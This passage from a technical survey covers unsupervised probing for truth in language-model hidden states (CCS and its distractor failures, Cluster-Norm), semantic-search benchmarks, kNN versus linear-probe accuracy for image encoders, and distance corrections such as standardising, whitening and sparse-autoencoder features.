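3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Otherwise, the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each state into a probability that the statement is true. If p is the probability for the "Yes" statement and r is the probability for the "No" statement, the loss for the pair is

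   (p + r − 1)² + min(p, r)².

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, since one of them should be close to 0. Without the second term, a probe that always gave 0.5 would have a perfect score. The answer is "Yes" if the average of p and 1 − r is above 0.5.

The loss does not determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used the labels for that one choice, picking the more accurate option when they scored the probe.

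Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also remained accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one. In UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the added answers were correct, so the model may have been reacting to an unfamiliar kind of prompt rather than to false information.

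### Why truth was easy to find

Burns and colleagues argue that truth is a prominent feature. CCS often needed few examples and sometimes did well with a single pair of statements. A much simpler method they tried subtracts one state in each pair from the other, finds the first principal component of these differences, and divides the pairs by whether they fall above or below zero on it. Its accuracy averaged 70.1%, almost as high as that of CCS.

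This shows that truth is prominent among the differences, which is weaker than showing that it is prominent among the hidden states themselves. The two statements in a pair share their topic and nearly all their wording, so subtraction cancels most of what usually dominates distances. The design of the pairs therefore partly replaces the labels used in an ordinary probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly notes that even CCS needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

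The loss also favours prominent features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* compares probes trained on Llama-2-7B with both terms of the loss and with each term alone. On five datasets, average accuracy was 87–100% with both terms, 81–100% with confidence alone and 60–70% with consistency alone. Consistency alone did little better when the researchers prevented the probe from giving 0.5 every time. Along a direction where the states hardly vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so almost any pair looks consistent. The confidence term moves the probe towards directions with more variance.

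Searching by variance alone can still miss the difference between true and false answers. The next table gives results from hidden states at the full stop after the answer, where other differences within a pair can be larger.

| Dataset | First component of the differences | Most accurate of the first five components | CCS, median run | Covariance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 51% | 97% (second) | 98% | 99% |
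| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% | 93% |
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 92% | 93% |

The paper introduces the covariance method, which looks for the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" states have the most negative covariance. Along any direction, the variance of the differences is the variance of the "Yes" states plus the variance of the "No" states, minus twice their covariance. The method drops the first two variances because they can be large even when the states in a pair do not have opposite values, whereas a negative covariance requires opposite values.

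Even then, the strongest contrast may not be truth, and a search without labels has no information about which contrast the researcher wants. In COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the two possible answers often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. The method's first direction followed sentiment, while its second identified the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. Another version divides by the variance along each direction, which removes the preference for high variance, but its first direction scored only 52%.

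### Planted words and simulated opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, let v be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p = v and r = 1 − v has a consistency loss of (v + 1 − v − 1)² = 0 and a confidence loss of min(v, 1 − v)² = 0. This probe achieves the lowest possible loss even though its answers show only whether the question has that property.

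The proof does not show that a linear probe can produce those values or that training would find them, so the researchers tested this with planted features. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. For each review, they paired a statement that it was positive with a statement that it was negative. They added "Banana" to both statements in half of the pairs and "Shed" to both in the other half.

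When a word was added to the reviews, the accuracy of three label-free methods (CCS, the first principal component and k-means) at classifying sentiment fell to about 50%. The first principal component and k-means instead identified the added word with high accuracy. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, also identified the word, some with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with labels still classified sentiment well.

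A more realistic version added a character's randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, resisted a single statement of the opinion but showed the same pattern when the prompt repeated it several times.

In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for companies while answering well on other topics. The first principal component and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

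Label-free methods sometimes found the correct answer despite the planted words. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla to choose between two topics for a text, the first principal component corresponded to the correct choice and the second to the planted word, and both PCA and k-means found the correct choice. In a smaller model, T5-11B, every label-free method was close to chance on this task, although a probe trained with labels could solve it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the information was there but not prominent enough for the label-free methods to find. The probe is weak evidence of this because they scored it on its own training data, but Burns and colleagues had found that probes on T5 averaged 84.6% on held-out data across their ten datasets.

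### Removing the distraction first

A word added to both statements can mislead a method based on their differences, even though subtraction should cancel it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that this happens because the network also represents combinations of features. Let a be +1 for the statement that a review is positive and −1 for the statement that it is negative, and let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A coordinate equal to a × b has opposite values in the two statements, so subtraction does not cancel it. In the "positive" statement it equals b, so a CCS probe can use it to identify the added word.

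Truth has the same form. If t is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, a statement is true when a × t is +1. CCS cannot distinguish these two products, and subtracting the average "positive" state removes neither, because both average to zero over the whole dataset. But among the "Banana" pairs alone, a × b is the same in every "positive" statement, so subtracting that group's average removes it. This subtraction does not remove truth, because a × t still varies from one review to another.

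Cluster-Norm uses this difference. It first averages the two states in each pair, which cancels both products but keeps b, and clusters the averages with a density-based method. It then subtracts the means and rescales the states separately within each cluster, and trains the label-free probe as usual. The table gives accuracy on Mistral-7B before and after this step.

| Task | CCS | First component of the differences | Probe with labels |
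|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words | 53% → 77% | 51% → 81% | 94% |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% → 77% | 68% → 69% | 85% |
| Misleading factual claims, plain prompt | 66% → 65% | 66% → 66% | 81% |
| Misleading factual claims, expert prompt | 76% → 76% | 79% → 79% | 81% |

The expert prompt introduces a Professor Smith, who takes claims literally and avoids common myths. This prompt raised the accuracy of the label-free methods, with or without Cluster-Norm, but probes trained with labels decoded the truth of the claims about equally well under both prompts. The prompt therefore mainly affected whether a label-free search could find this information.

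Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate what a model knows from the beliefs it attributes to a character. A character's answers can be just as consistent as the model's own. The method also depends on distractors forming clusters, so a distractor too faint in the averages to form one could remain.

The danger may vary between models. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion had less effect in the models they tested than in the earlier study, and they could not reproduce the experiment about companies in any of three models.

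### Distractions that occur in real data

A later label-free method, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. The paper shows the method's limits with pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun was always labeled "better". The method did no better than guessing. A probe could probably detect the word "sun" easily, but there was no reason for the model to connect the word with a poem's quality.

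*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses distractors closer to those a real application might contain. The task was to recognise correct solutions to maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt said a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the character's agreement was the most prominent of these features.

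Another test used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers from nearly every method matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components. A probe trained with labels on an easier task, comparing numbers, also failed, so labels from a different task do not necessarily solve the problem.

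Normalisation can also cause problems when the training data is unbalanced. If every proposed answer is correct, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA did much worse on maths problems in this case. The same problem should arise when every proposed answer is wrong, but there both methods did at least as well as on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

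No tested method was reliable across all the challenges. Combining several probes, or mixing label-free training with labels from an easier task, helped in some cases. Testing Cluster-Norm on some of the data did not change the overall conclusion.

### What a cluster is evidence of

K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so a group is not by itself evidence of a distinct category. If the hidden states form a single Gaussian cloud, k-means with two groups still cuts it through the middle, and the split accounts for 64% of the variance along the first principal component. Repeating the analysis on new data, or testing for a sparse region between the groups, can help show whether the division is real.

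If the division is real, some prominent feature separates the groups, but it may not be the one the researcher was looking for. Farquhar and colleagues could identify the feature because they had added it to the data. With other data, researchers can compare the groups with known properties of the inputs, such as prompt template, text length and speaker. If the groups match one of these properties well on held-out data, that property is decodable.

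Failing to find a matching cluster is much weaker evidence about whether the information is present. The feature may be faint, or the method may have found the wrong number of groups or divided the data by a stronger feature. Only a test with labels can distinguish these cases from one in which the information is missing.

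## Nearest-neighbour search in texts and images

A search engine, unlike a clustering method, starts with a description of what to find. But most semantic search still depends on the same distances. An encoder gives each document one vector in advance, and the system returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

Most systems rank documents by cosine similarity. If q and d are the vectors for a query and a document, both scaled to length 1, then

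‖q − d‖² = 2 − 2qᵀd,

so cosine and Euclidean distance give the same ranking. The term qᵀd is a weighted sum of the document's coordinates, like the score of a linear probe, but the weights come from the query's vector instead of from labelled examples. Suppose a bank searches its messages for "anxious customers". A probe trained on labelled messages could learn to detect an anxious tone. The query's vector may instead lie closest to messages that mention anxiety, such as a calm question about whether an insurance policy covers therapy.

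### Searching for what a text implies

Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026), in *OBLIQ-Bench*, tested searches of this kind. Their five tasks ask for properties that the documents rarely state in words:

- tweets about an armed conflict that imply a given stance without expressing it
- conversations in which a chatbot makes a particular kind of mistake, such as breaking a formatting rule it received several turns earlier
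- maths problems that yield to the same proof technique
- passages by the same author on different subjects
- one exchange from a congressional hearing, described only by its tone and dynamics

For the first three tasks, language models read every document once and described the relevant property. The researchers grouped documents with similar descriptions, and a model wrote a query for each group, avoiding the documents' vocabulary. For the last two tasks, the correct answers come from known authorship and known source passages.

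The table gives NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Gemini-Embedding-2 was the best of the three encoders that use one vector per document. The search agent combines this encoder with the language model GPT-5.2. In each of four rounds, GPT-5.2 writes a query, reads the 25 documents returned and takes notes. In the last column, GPT-5.2 reads and ranks a pool of about 300 candidates, to which the researchers added any relevant documents that were missing.

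| Task | Documents | Gemini-Embedding-2 | Search agent | GPT-5.2 reading candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied stance | 72,122 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.436 |
| Chatbot mistakes | 507,729 | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.431 |
| Proof technique | 3,508 | 0.147 | 0.207 | 0.329 |
| Author's style | 10,389 | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.515 |
| Hearing passage | 213,650 | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0.913 |

On the maths task, GPT-5.2's score rose to 0.473 when it could also read the solutions, where the proof technique is visible.

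GPT-5.2's task was easier than the encoder's, because it ranked a few hundred documents that always included the relevant ones. For three of the tasks, Tchuindjo and colleagues therefore also tested Gemini-Embedding-2 on pools with the relevant documents added. GPT-5.2 stayed far ahead at every pool size they compared. Related GPT models also produced many of the relevance labels, so GPT-5.2 may lead because it tends to agree with those labels. That cannot explain its lead on the author's style or the hearing passages, where the answers do not depend on model-generated labels.

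The failures differ by task. On the tweet task, one system often returned posts that matched the topic but stated the stance openly, when the task required it to be implicit. On the author-style task, having GPT-5.2 rewrite the passage as a search query cut the score from 0.164 to 0.018, probably because the rewrite kept the topic and lost the style. BM25, which only matches words, scored 0.077 on the same task and beat two neural encoders from the Qwen family. The larger of these encoders did worse than the smaller one on three of the five tasks.

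LateOn, a small model with 149 million parameters, keeps a vector for every token and compares texts token by token, so averaging doesn't dilute a brief signal. It beat Gemini-Embedding-2 on the hearing passages, scoring 0.083 against 0.059, but scored only 0.010 on the tweets.

Many older benchmarks do not show this contrast. On several, strong retrievers achieve most of the performance of a reasoning model that reads the candidates. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on what the queries ask for.

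### What a failed search says about the vectors

GPT-5.2 reads the texts, so its success shows that the texts contain the property but doesn't show that the encoder's vectors do. Tchuindjo and colleagues did not train probes on the vectors. A relevant tweet may rank low because the encoder discarded its stance or because the stance has little effect on the distance to the query.

Search metrics are also much stricter than the metrics researchers usually report for probes. Suppose a method separates relevant tweets from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.95, and the scores in both groups are Gaussian with the same spread. About 1% of the irrelevant tweets then score higher than a typical relevant one. That is about 720 tweets in a collection of 72,122, so the first ten results would contain few relevant ones. A good probe could therefore do almost as badly at search as the encoders did.

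Conversely, a property can strongly affect distances even when the search performs poorly. With Gemini-Embedding-2, the ten passages nearest to a given passage included 13% of the author's other passages, compared with about 0.1% for ten passages chosen at random. Style clearly affects which passages are neighbours, though not enough to make the search useful.

Embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its vector, gives a better idea of how much information a vector can hold. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model that generates a candidate text, computes its vector and uses the difference from the original vector to improve the candidate. After several rounds, the model recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Anything a reader could infer from those texts, including their tone and implied opinions, was therefore available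 in their vectors.

Exact recovery requires only that different texts have distinguishable vectors. Two sentences that differ by a "not" can have vectors that are very close together but still distinguishable, so recovery can succeed even when a sentence's nearest neighbour means the opposite. Successful recovery is also weak evidence about whether a linear probe would work, because the recovery process is highly non-linear. Most documents in OBLIQ-Bench are much longer than 32 tokens, and its encoders are different, so their vectors may have lost more information.

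### The same text encoders under both tests

A direct comparison of probing and retrieval needs the same labels for both tests. Viviers, de Bruin and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* while choosing an encoder for a map of the research literature. They used 57,606 papers with subject headings from MeSH, the standard vocabulary for indexing medical research. A linear probe predicted each paper's headings from its vector. In the retrieval test, they ranked papers by cosine similarity to a query paper and counted how many headings each result shared with it.

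| Method | Probe: ranking of correct headings | Retrieval: NDCG@10 | Headings shared with the ten nearest papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.466 | 0.267 | 4.56 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT-large | 0.383 | 0.126 | 3.44 |
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | – | 0.243 | 4.31 |

Qwen scores higher than ModernBERT on both tests, but with only two encoders, the tests would agree half the time by chance. The size of the difference is more informative. Qwen's probe score is about 22% higher, while its NDCG is more than twice as high. ModernBERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about a paper's subject, but their nearest neighbours reflect that subject less well than the results of plain word matching do.

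Viviers and colleagues also report how often the ten nearest papers shared at least one heading with the query, which was 99% for Qwen and 95% for ModernBERT. But random results would have reached about 87%, because the average query shared a heading with more than 50,000 of the papers.

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, asked whether overlap between nearest neighbours could predict how well an encoder does on standard benchmarks. They used 25 encoders and datasets of paired texts, such as questions with their answers or sentences with their translations. For each pair, they measured how much the ten nearest neighbours of one text overlap with those of the other. They correlated the encoders' average overlaps with their benchmark scores.

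| Dataset | Pairs | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba, ten languages | Sentence and translation | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| ARCChallenge | Question and answer | 0.89 |
| WebFAQ, 13 languages | Question and answer | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| SummEval | Document and summary | 0.64 |
| RTE3, four languages | Passage and contradicting statement | −0.23 to 0.39 |

The high correlations are less surprising given that the translation and question-answering benchmarks also score encoders by which texts lie closest. The correlations relate one property of the distances to another, so they aren't evidence that encoders with more decodable information have better nearest neighbours.

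RTE3 is the exception. A passage and a statement that contradicts it usually share a topic, so their neighbours may overlap whether or not the encoder represents the contradiction. Myntti and colleagues also used independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions without labels, to measure whether the difference between paired texts was concentrated in a few directions. On RTE3 in English, French and Italian, this measure had correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 with the benchmark scores. A contrast may therefore lie along a few directions even when comparing neighbours doesn't detect it. However, the dataset has only 90 pairs, and the measure's correlation on SummEval was 0.18.

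### Paired scores for image encoders

Image researchers routinely report both a linear probe and kNN for the same encoder, usually on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The encoders in these comparisons learn from pictures without labels, by several methods:

- Contrastive training gives two altered copies of a picture, such as different crops, similar vectors and pushes the vectors of other pictures away.
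- Self-distillation trains a network to match the output that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for another crop of the same picture.
- Masked training hides much of a picture and trains the network to fill in the missing parts.

*Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (De Plaen, Jha and colleagues, 2026) collects paired scores for many encoders. The table gives percentage accuracy for two architectures, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B.

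| Encoder | Training | kNN | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | Contrastive | 60.7 | 69.3 | 8.6 |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | Contrastive | 68.9 | 74.6 | 5.7 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | Self-distillation | 67.5 | 75.3 | 7.8 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | Contrastive | 71.4 | 76.7 | 5.3 |
| DINO, ViT-B | Self-distillation | 76.1 | 78.2 | 2.1 |
| iBOT, ViT-B | Self-distillation and masking | 77.1 | 79.5 | 2.4 |
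| MAE, ViT-B | Masking | 27.1 | 68.0 | 40.9 |
| SimMIM, ViT-B | Masking | 16.1 | 56.7 | 40.6 |

MAE (a masked autoencoder) and SimCLR score almost the same with a linear probe, but kNN is right more than twice as often with SimCLR. MAE's neighbours still carry a lot of information about the class, since kNN does far better with them than random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time.

### Rankings agree more than scores do

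In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested 26 image encoders with the same settings. The rank correlation between linear-probe and kNN accuracy on ImageNet was 0.99. The two tests also predicted the encoders' rankings on eleven other datasets about equally well, with average correlations of 0.85 for the linear probe and 0.84 for kNN.

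Two tests can rank encoders in nearly the same order even when their scores differ widely. In the collection by De Plaen and colleagues, seven ViT-B encoders have both scores. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.96, although the gaps between them range from 2.1 to 40.9 points. MAE and SimMIM come last on both tests, so they do not reduce the agreement in rank.

How closely linear-probe and kNN scores agree also depends on the range of encoders compared. Marks and colleagues included early methods with kNN accuracy as low as 12% and others above 75%, which almost any sensible test would separate. Among the nine ResNet-50 encoders in the newer collection that have both scores, kNN accuracy ranges only from 60.7% to 70.9%, and the rank correlation is 0.79. SwAV, for example, ties for third on the linear probe but comes seventh on kNN. Some of this disagreement may be because the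 scores come from different papers with different settings.

The correlation of 0.99 also holds only after normalisation, which rescales every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. This changes the distances, so the correlation does not strictly describe the encoders' original geometry. Normalisation made little difference to some encoders but greatly improved others, especially those trained by masking. Part of the gap for masked encoders may therefore come from a few coordinates with a very large scale.

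Poorly scaled features can also hurt the probe. Without normalisation, the encoder SimSiam scored 57.5% with kNN but only 38.1% with a linear probe, although its published linear score is 71.3%. For MoCo v2, normalisation raised the linear score from 60.0% to 70.4% and left kNN almost unchanged. Marks and colleagues trained every probe with the same standard settings, which evidently did not suit unscaled features. When kNN beats a linear probe by a wide margin, it is worth checking how the probe was trained before looking for curved classes.

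### How the training objective affects the gap

Contrastive training works directly on the quantity that kNN uses. For two copies of a picture with cosine similarity a, and similarities b₁, b₂ and so on between one copy and other pictures, the loss is

−log [e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + e^(b₁/τ) + e^(b₂/τ) + …)],

where τ is a number that controls how strongly the closest pictures count. The loss falls as a rises and as the other similarities fall. A masked autoencoder's loss compares the reconstruction with the original picture and never compares the vectors of two pictures. Nothing in it rewards the network for placing two dogs closer together than a dog and a car, provided that it can fill in the missing parts of both.

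A model trained with masking can still produce good nearest neighbours. iBOT also predicts masked content but combines this with self-distillation, and the gap between its linear-probe and nearest-neighbour accuracy is only 2.4 points.

Ordinary contrastive training leaves some gap between linear and kNN scores because it has no labels. It treats photographs of two different dogs as different pictures and pushes them apart, as it would a dog and a car. Supervised contrastive training uses the class labels to pull all the dogs together. *SINCERE* (Feeney and Hughes, 2023) compares two such supervised losses and reports nearly equal linear and kNN scores.

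| Training loss and dataset | Linear probe | Nearest neighbour | Five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon, CIFAR-10 | 95.78% | 95.53% | 95.57% |
| SINCERE, CIFAR-10 | 95.93% | 95.88% | 95.91% |
| SupCon, CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 76.54% | 76.31% |
| SINCERE, CIFAR-100 | 75.86% | 76.23% | 76.13% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are datasets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The linear probe and kNN differ by at most 0.58 points, and kNN is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100.

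The two losses nevertheless produce very different distances. SupCon, the older one, has the flaw that while it pulls two dogs together, it treats the other dogs in the batch as pictures to push away. SINCERE leaves those other dogs out of the calculation. For each test picture, Feeney and Hughes measured the similarity to the nearest training picture of the same class and to the nearest one of another class. On CIFAR-10, the medians of these two similarities differed by 0.27 with SupCon and 0.85 with SINCERE. Yet kNN accuracy was nearly the same. With a single neighbour, the result depends only on which picture is closest, not on how much closer it is. Accuracy was also about equal with five neighbours, whose votes were weighted by similarity.

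The agreement covers only the classes the networks were trained to separate. Feeney and Hughes also tested encoders trained on 100 ImageNet classes on new tasks, such as recognising aircraft models. Linear probes reached 44.9% there with SINCERE and 38.6% with SupCon, but there are no kNN scores to compare with these. Supervised contrastive training tends to remove differences within a class, so it gives no reason to expect nearest neighbours to share a feature that varies among pictures of the same class.

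### Separating the objective from everything else

Encoders usually differ in more than their training objective, and neither the objective nor the architecture alone predicts the gap between kNN and linear-probing accuracy. DINO's gap is 7.8 points with ResNet-50, 2.5 with a small transformer and 2.1 with ViT-B, so the close agreement between its kNN and linear-probing results depends partly on the architecture. MoCo v3's gap hardly changes, from 5.7 points with ResNet-50 to 5.3 with ViT-B.

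In a more controlled comparison, De Plaen and colleagues used three methods to train ResNet-50 for 200 passes through ImageNet, once with two large crops of each picture and once with several small crops added. The small crops had their own predictor, a part of the network used only in training.

| Method | kNN | Linear probe | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 63.1% → 69.5% | 70.7% → 74.7% | 7.6 → 5.2 |
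| SimSiam | 60.2% → 65.3% | 69.9% → 73.9% | 9.7 → 8.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 64.5% → 68.7% | 71.4% → 75.2% | 6.9 → 6.5 |

The small crops helped kNN more than the linear probe in all three methods, though only slightly in MoCo v3. For BYOL, using four large crops instead of two raised both scores by only about one point, so the number of crops explains little of the improvement. Matching a small part of a picture to the whole may favour features that the parts share, such as the kind of object, but the experiment does not test this. Replacing two of the small crops with a large view that had a region blanked out raised both scores slightly further but did not consistently change the gap between them.

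Nearly all these image results concern object classes, which stay the same when a picture is cropped or its colours are changed. Training methods that match altered copies of a picture therefore favour class over the properties that were altered. The same encoders could show a much larger gap for an object's position or colour, or could have lost that information altogether. Accuracy on ImageNet classes cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

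## Changing the distance so that it reflects a chosen feature

Retraining an encoder can change which inputs lie close together, but it is expensive. A cheaper option is to keep the hidden states and change how we measure the distance between them. Most methods for doing this use

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀM(x − y),

where x and y are hidden states and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. If M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary squared Euclidean distance. A diagonal M gives each coordinate its own weight. Squared distances cannot be negative, so M must have the form BᵀB for some matrix B, and the new distance is the ordinary distance between Bx and By. A search system can therefore multiply all its vectors by B once and leave the rest of its software unchanged.

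Some choices of M need only a sample of hidden states. Others need a description of the feature or labelled examples of it.

### Why random words looked alike

Early corrections responded to anisotropy, the tendency of word representations to point in similar directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between hidden states of randomly chosen words. The average would be about 0 if the states pointed equally in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo were also anisotropic.

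A cosine similarity is hard to interpret without knowing the average for randomly chosen words, so Ethayarajh subtracted that average from each score. After this correction, words from the same sentence were no more alike in GPT-2 than words chosen at random.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum of one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In layers 10 and 11 of the language model XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity. In word2vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate accounted for more than about 11%.

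A coordinate with a large constant value raises every cosine but has little effect on which pairs are most similar, while one that varies widely can change the ranking. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates that contributed most to the cosines and measured how much of the original cosines' variance the remaining coordinates explained.

| Model | One coordinate deleted | Three deleted |
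|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, last layer | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, last layer | 3% | 2% |
| word2vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In the last layers of these models, a few coordinates largely determined which words looked similar. These coordinates often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text.

### Centring, removing components and standardising

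Centring subtracts the average hidden state from every state, which can change cosines but not Euclidean distances.

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) centres fixed word vectors and then removes their leading principal components. This gives M = I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the removed components. The paper suggests removing about one component for every 100 dimensions. The first two components partly reflected how common a word was, so keeping them would have made common words look alike. On seven sets of human similarity ratings, the correction raised the correlation with the ratings by an average of 1.0 point out of 100 for word2vec and 2.4 points for GloVe, although GloVe's correlation fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on one set. The method assumes that the leading components contain nothing useful, so it can delete the feature a researcher wants if that feature is prominent.

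Standardising divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes M a diagonal matrix of inverse variances. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the corrections using human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising helped most consistently, although not in BERT's early layers. Removing seven components barely improved the match with the ratings in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Centring alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates still varied too much. After standardising, late layers matched the ratings about as well as middle layers did. The measure may therefore partly explain earlier reports that late layers lose information about word meaning.

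These corrections help when a few directions cause the problem. In the persona dialogues, neither centring nor removing up to 25 components improved the nearest neighbours.

### What whitening repairs and what it amplifies

Standardising treats each coordinate separately, so it can miss a dominant direction that combines several of them. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates:

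h′ = C^(−1/2)(h − m),

where m is the average hidden state and C is the total covariance matrix. The corresponding choice of M is C⁻¹. Whitened distances stay the same under any invertible linear map of the original states, as does the performance of the best linear probe.

The earlier clustering example had one coordinate for topic and one for mood. Both features were equally decodable, but mood accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. After whitening, each feature accounted for 40%.

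If the topic coordinate contains only rounding noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening makes that noise 100 times larger and reduces mood's share of the variance from 80% to 40%. With 100 such coordinates, whitening reduces mood's share from 78% to 0.8%.

In d dimensions, whitened states have a total variance of d. A feature with two equally common values and a Fisher distance of z then accounts for

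z² / [(4 + z²)d]

of that variance. For the 4,096-dimensional states of Llama-3.1-8B, this is at most 0.024%, however easily a probe can read the feature. Whitening therefore prevents any one direction from dominating, but it cannot make a single feature dominate either.

Small samples cause another problem. Suppose we whiten 4,097 or fewer of these states using their own covariance, ignoring directions in which they do not vary. If the states are in general position, every pair ends up exactly the same distance apart, so the distances carry no information about neighbours. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to C before inverting it, or whitening only the leading components, prevents this.

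Whitening can also make a representation appear structured. Lee and colleagues discuss a 2024 finding that a particular form of whitening makes the directions for separate concepts, such as gender and language, perpendicular. Later work showed that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular too, so the finding is weaker evidence of a special arrangement than it first seemed.

### Selecting features by description

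A researcher who can describe a feature but has no labelled examples of it can use a sparse autoencoder. This network learns a set of features without labels and converts a hidden state into a long list of their strengths, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original state. A language model then generates a description of each feature from passages that do and do not activate it.

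Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied this to layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, using an autoencoder with 65,536 features. For each text, they kept each feature's highest value across the tokens. To compare texts by tone, for example, they could keep only the features whose descriptions resembled "tone", which gives the others a weight of zero.

In one test, they clustered 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they focused on the past, present or future. By selecting features, they could cluster the paragraphs by each property in turn. Ordinary embeddings grouped the paragraphs by topic, and so did embeddings from a model that accepts instructions about what to represent.

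They also clustered 1,000 written solutions to maths problems. Ordinary embeddings separated problems about money from problems about time or counting. Clustering on the 500 features most related to step-by-step reasoning instead divided the solutions into those that used words like "first" and "then", those that used "so" and "since", and those that simply calculated. In the ordinary embedding space, these groups were only slightly tighter than random groups. They were also somewhat harder to recognise from their descriptions. A language model given only the descriptions put an average of 68% of each group's solutions in the right group, compared with 78% for the ordinary clusters.

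To test retrieval, Jiang and colleagues searched six collections of 10,000 texts for properties such as hedging or repetition. They scored each text with a weighted sum of the relevant features. The strongest baseline used OpenAI embeddings to search for example phrases written by a language model. The table gives mean average precision.

| Collection | Embeddings with example phrases | Autoencoder features | Both combined |
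|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed web text) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

In a search for responses stuck in a loop, the embeddings without example phrases returned a text about a model's memory becoming corrupted, while the features returned text that repeated itself. But results varied widely between queries. Among the chat prompts, the features raised the score for finding emojis from 0.066 to 0.480 and lowered the score for finding requests for jokes from 0.860 to 0.443.

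None of the baselines used the same Llama layer without the autoencoder, so some of the gain may come from the large model or from keeping the highest value across tokens, rather than from the features. Neither the method nor the ordinary embeddings recovered the labelled sentiments and emotions of tweets. If an autoencoder has learned many features for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

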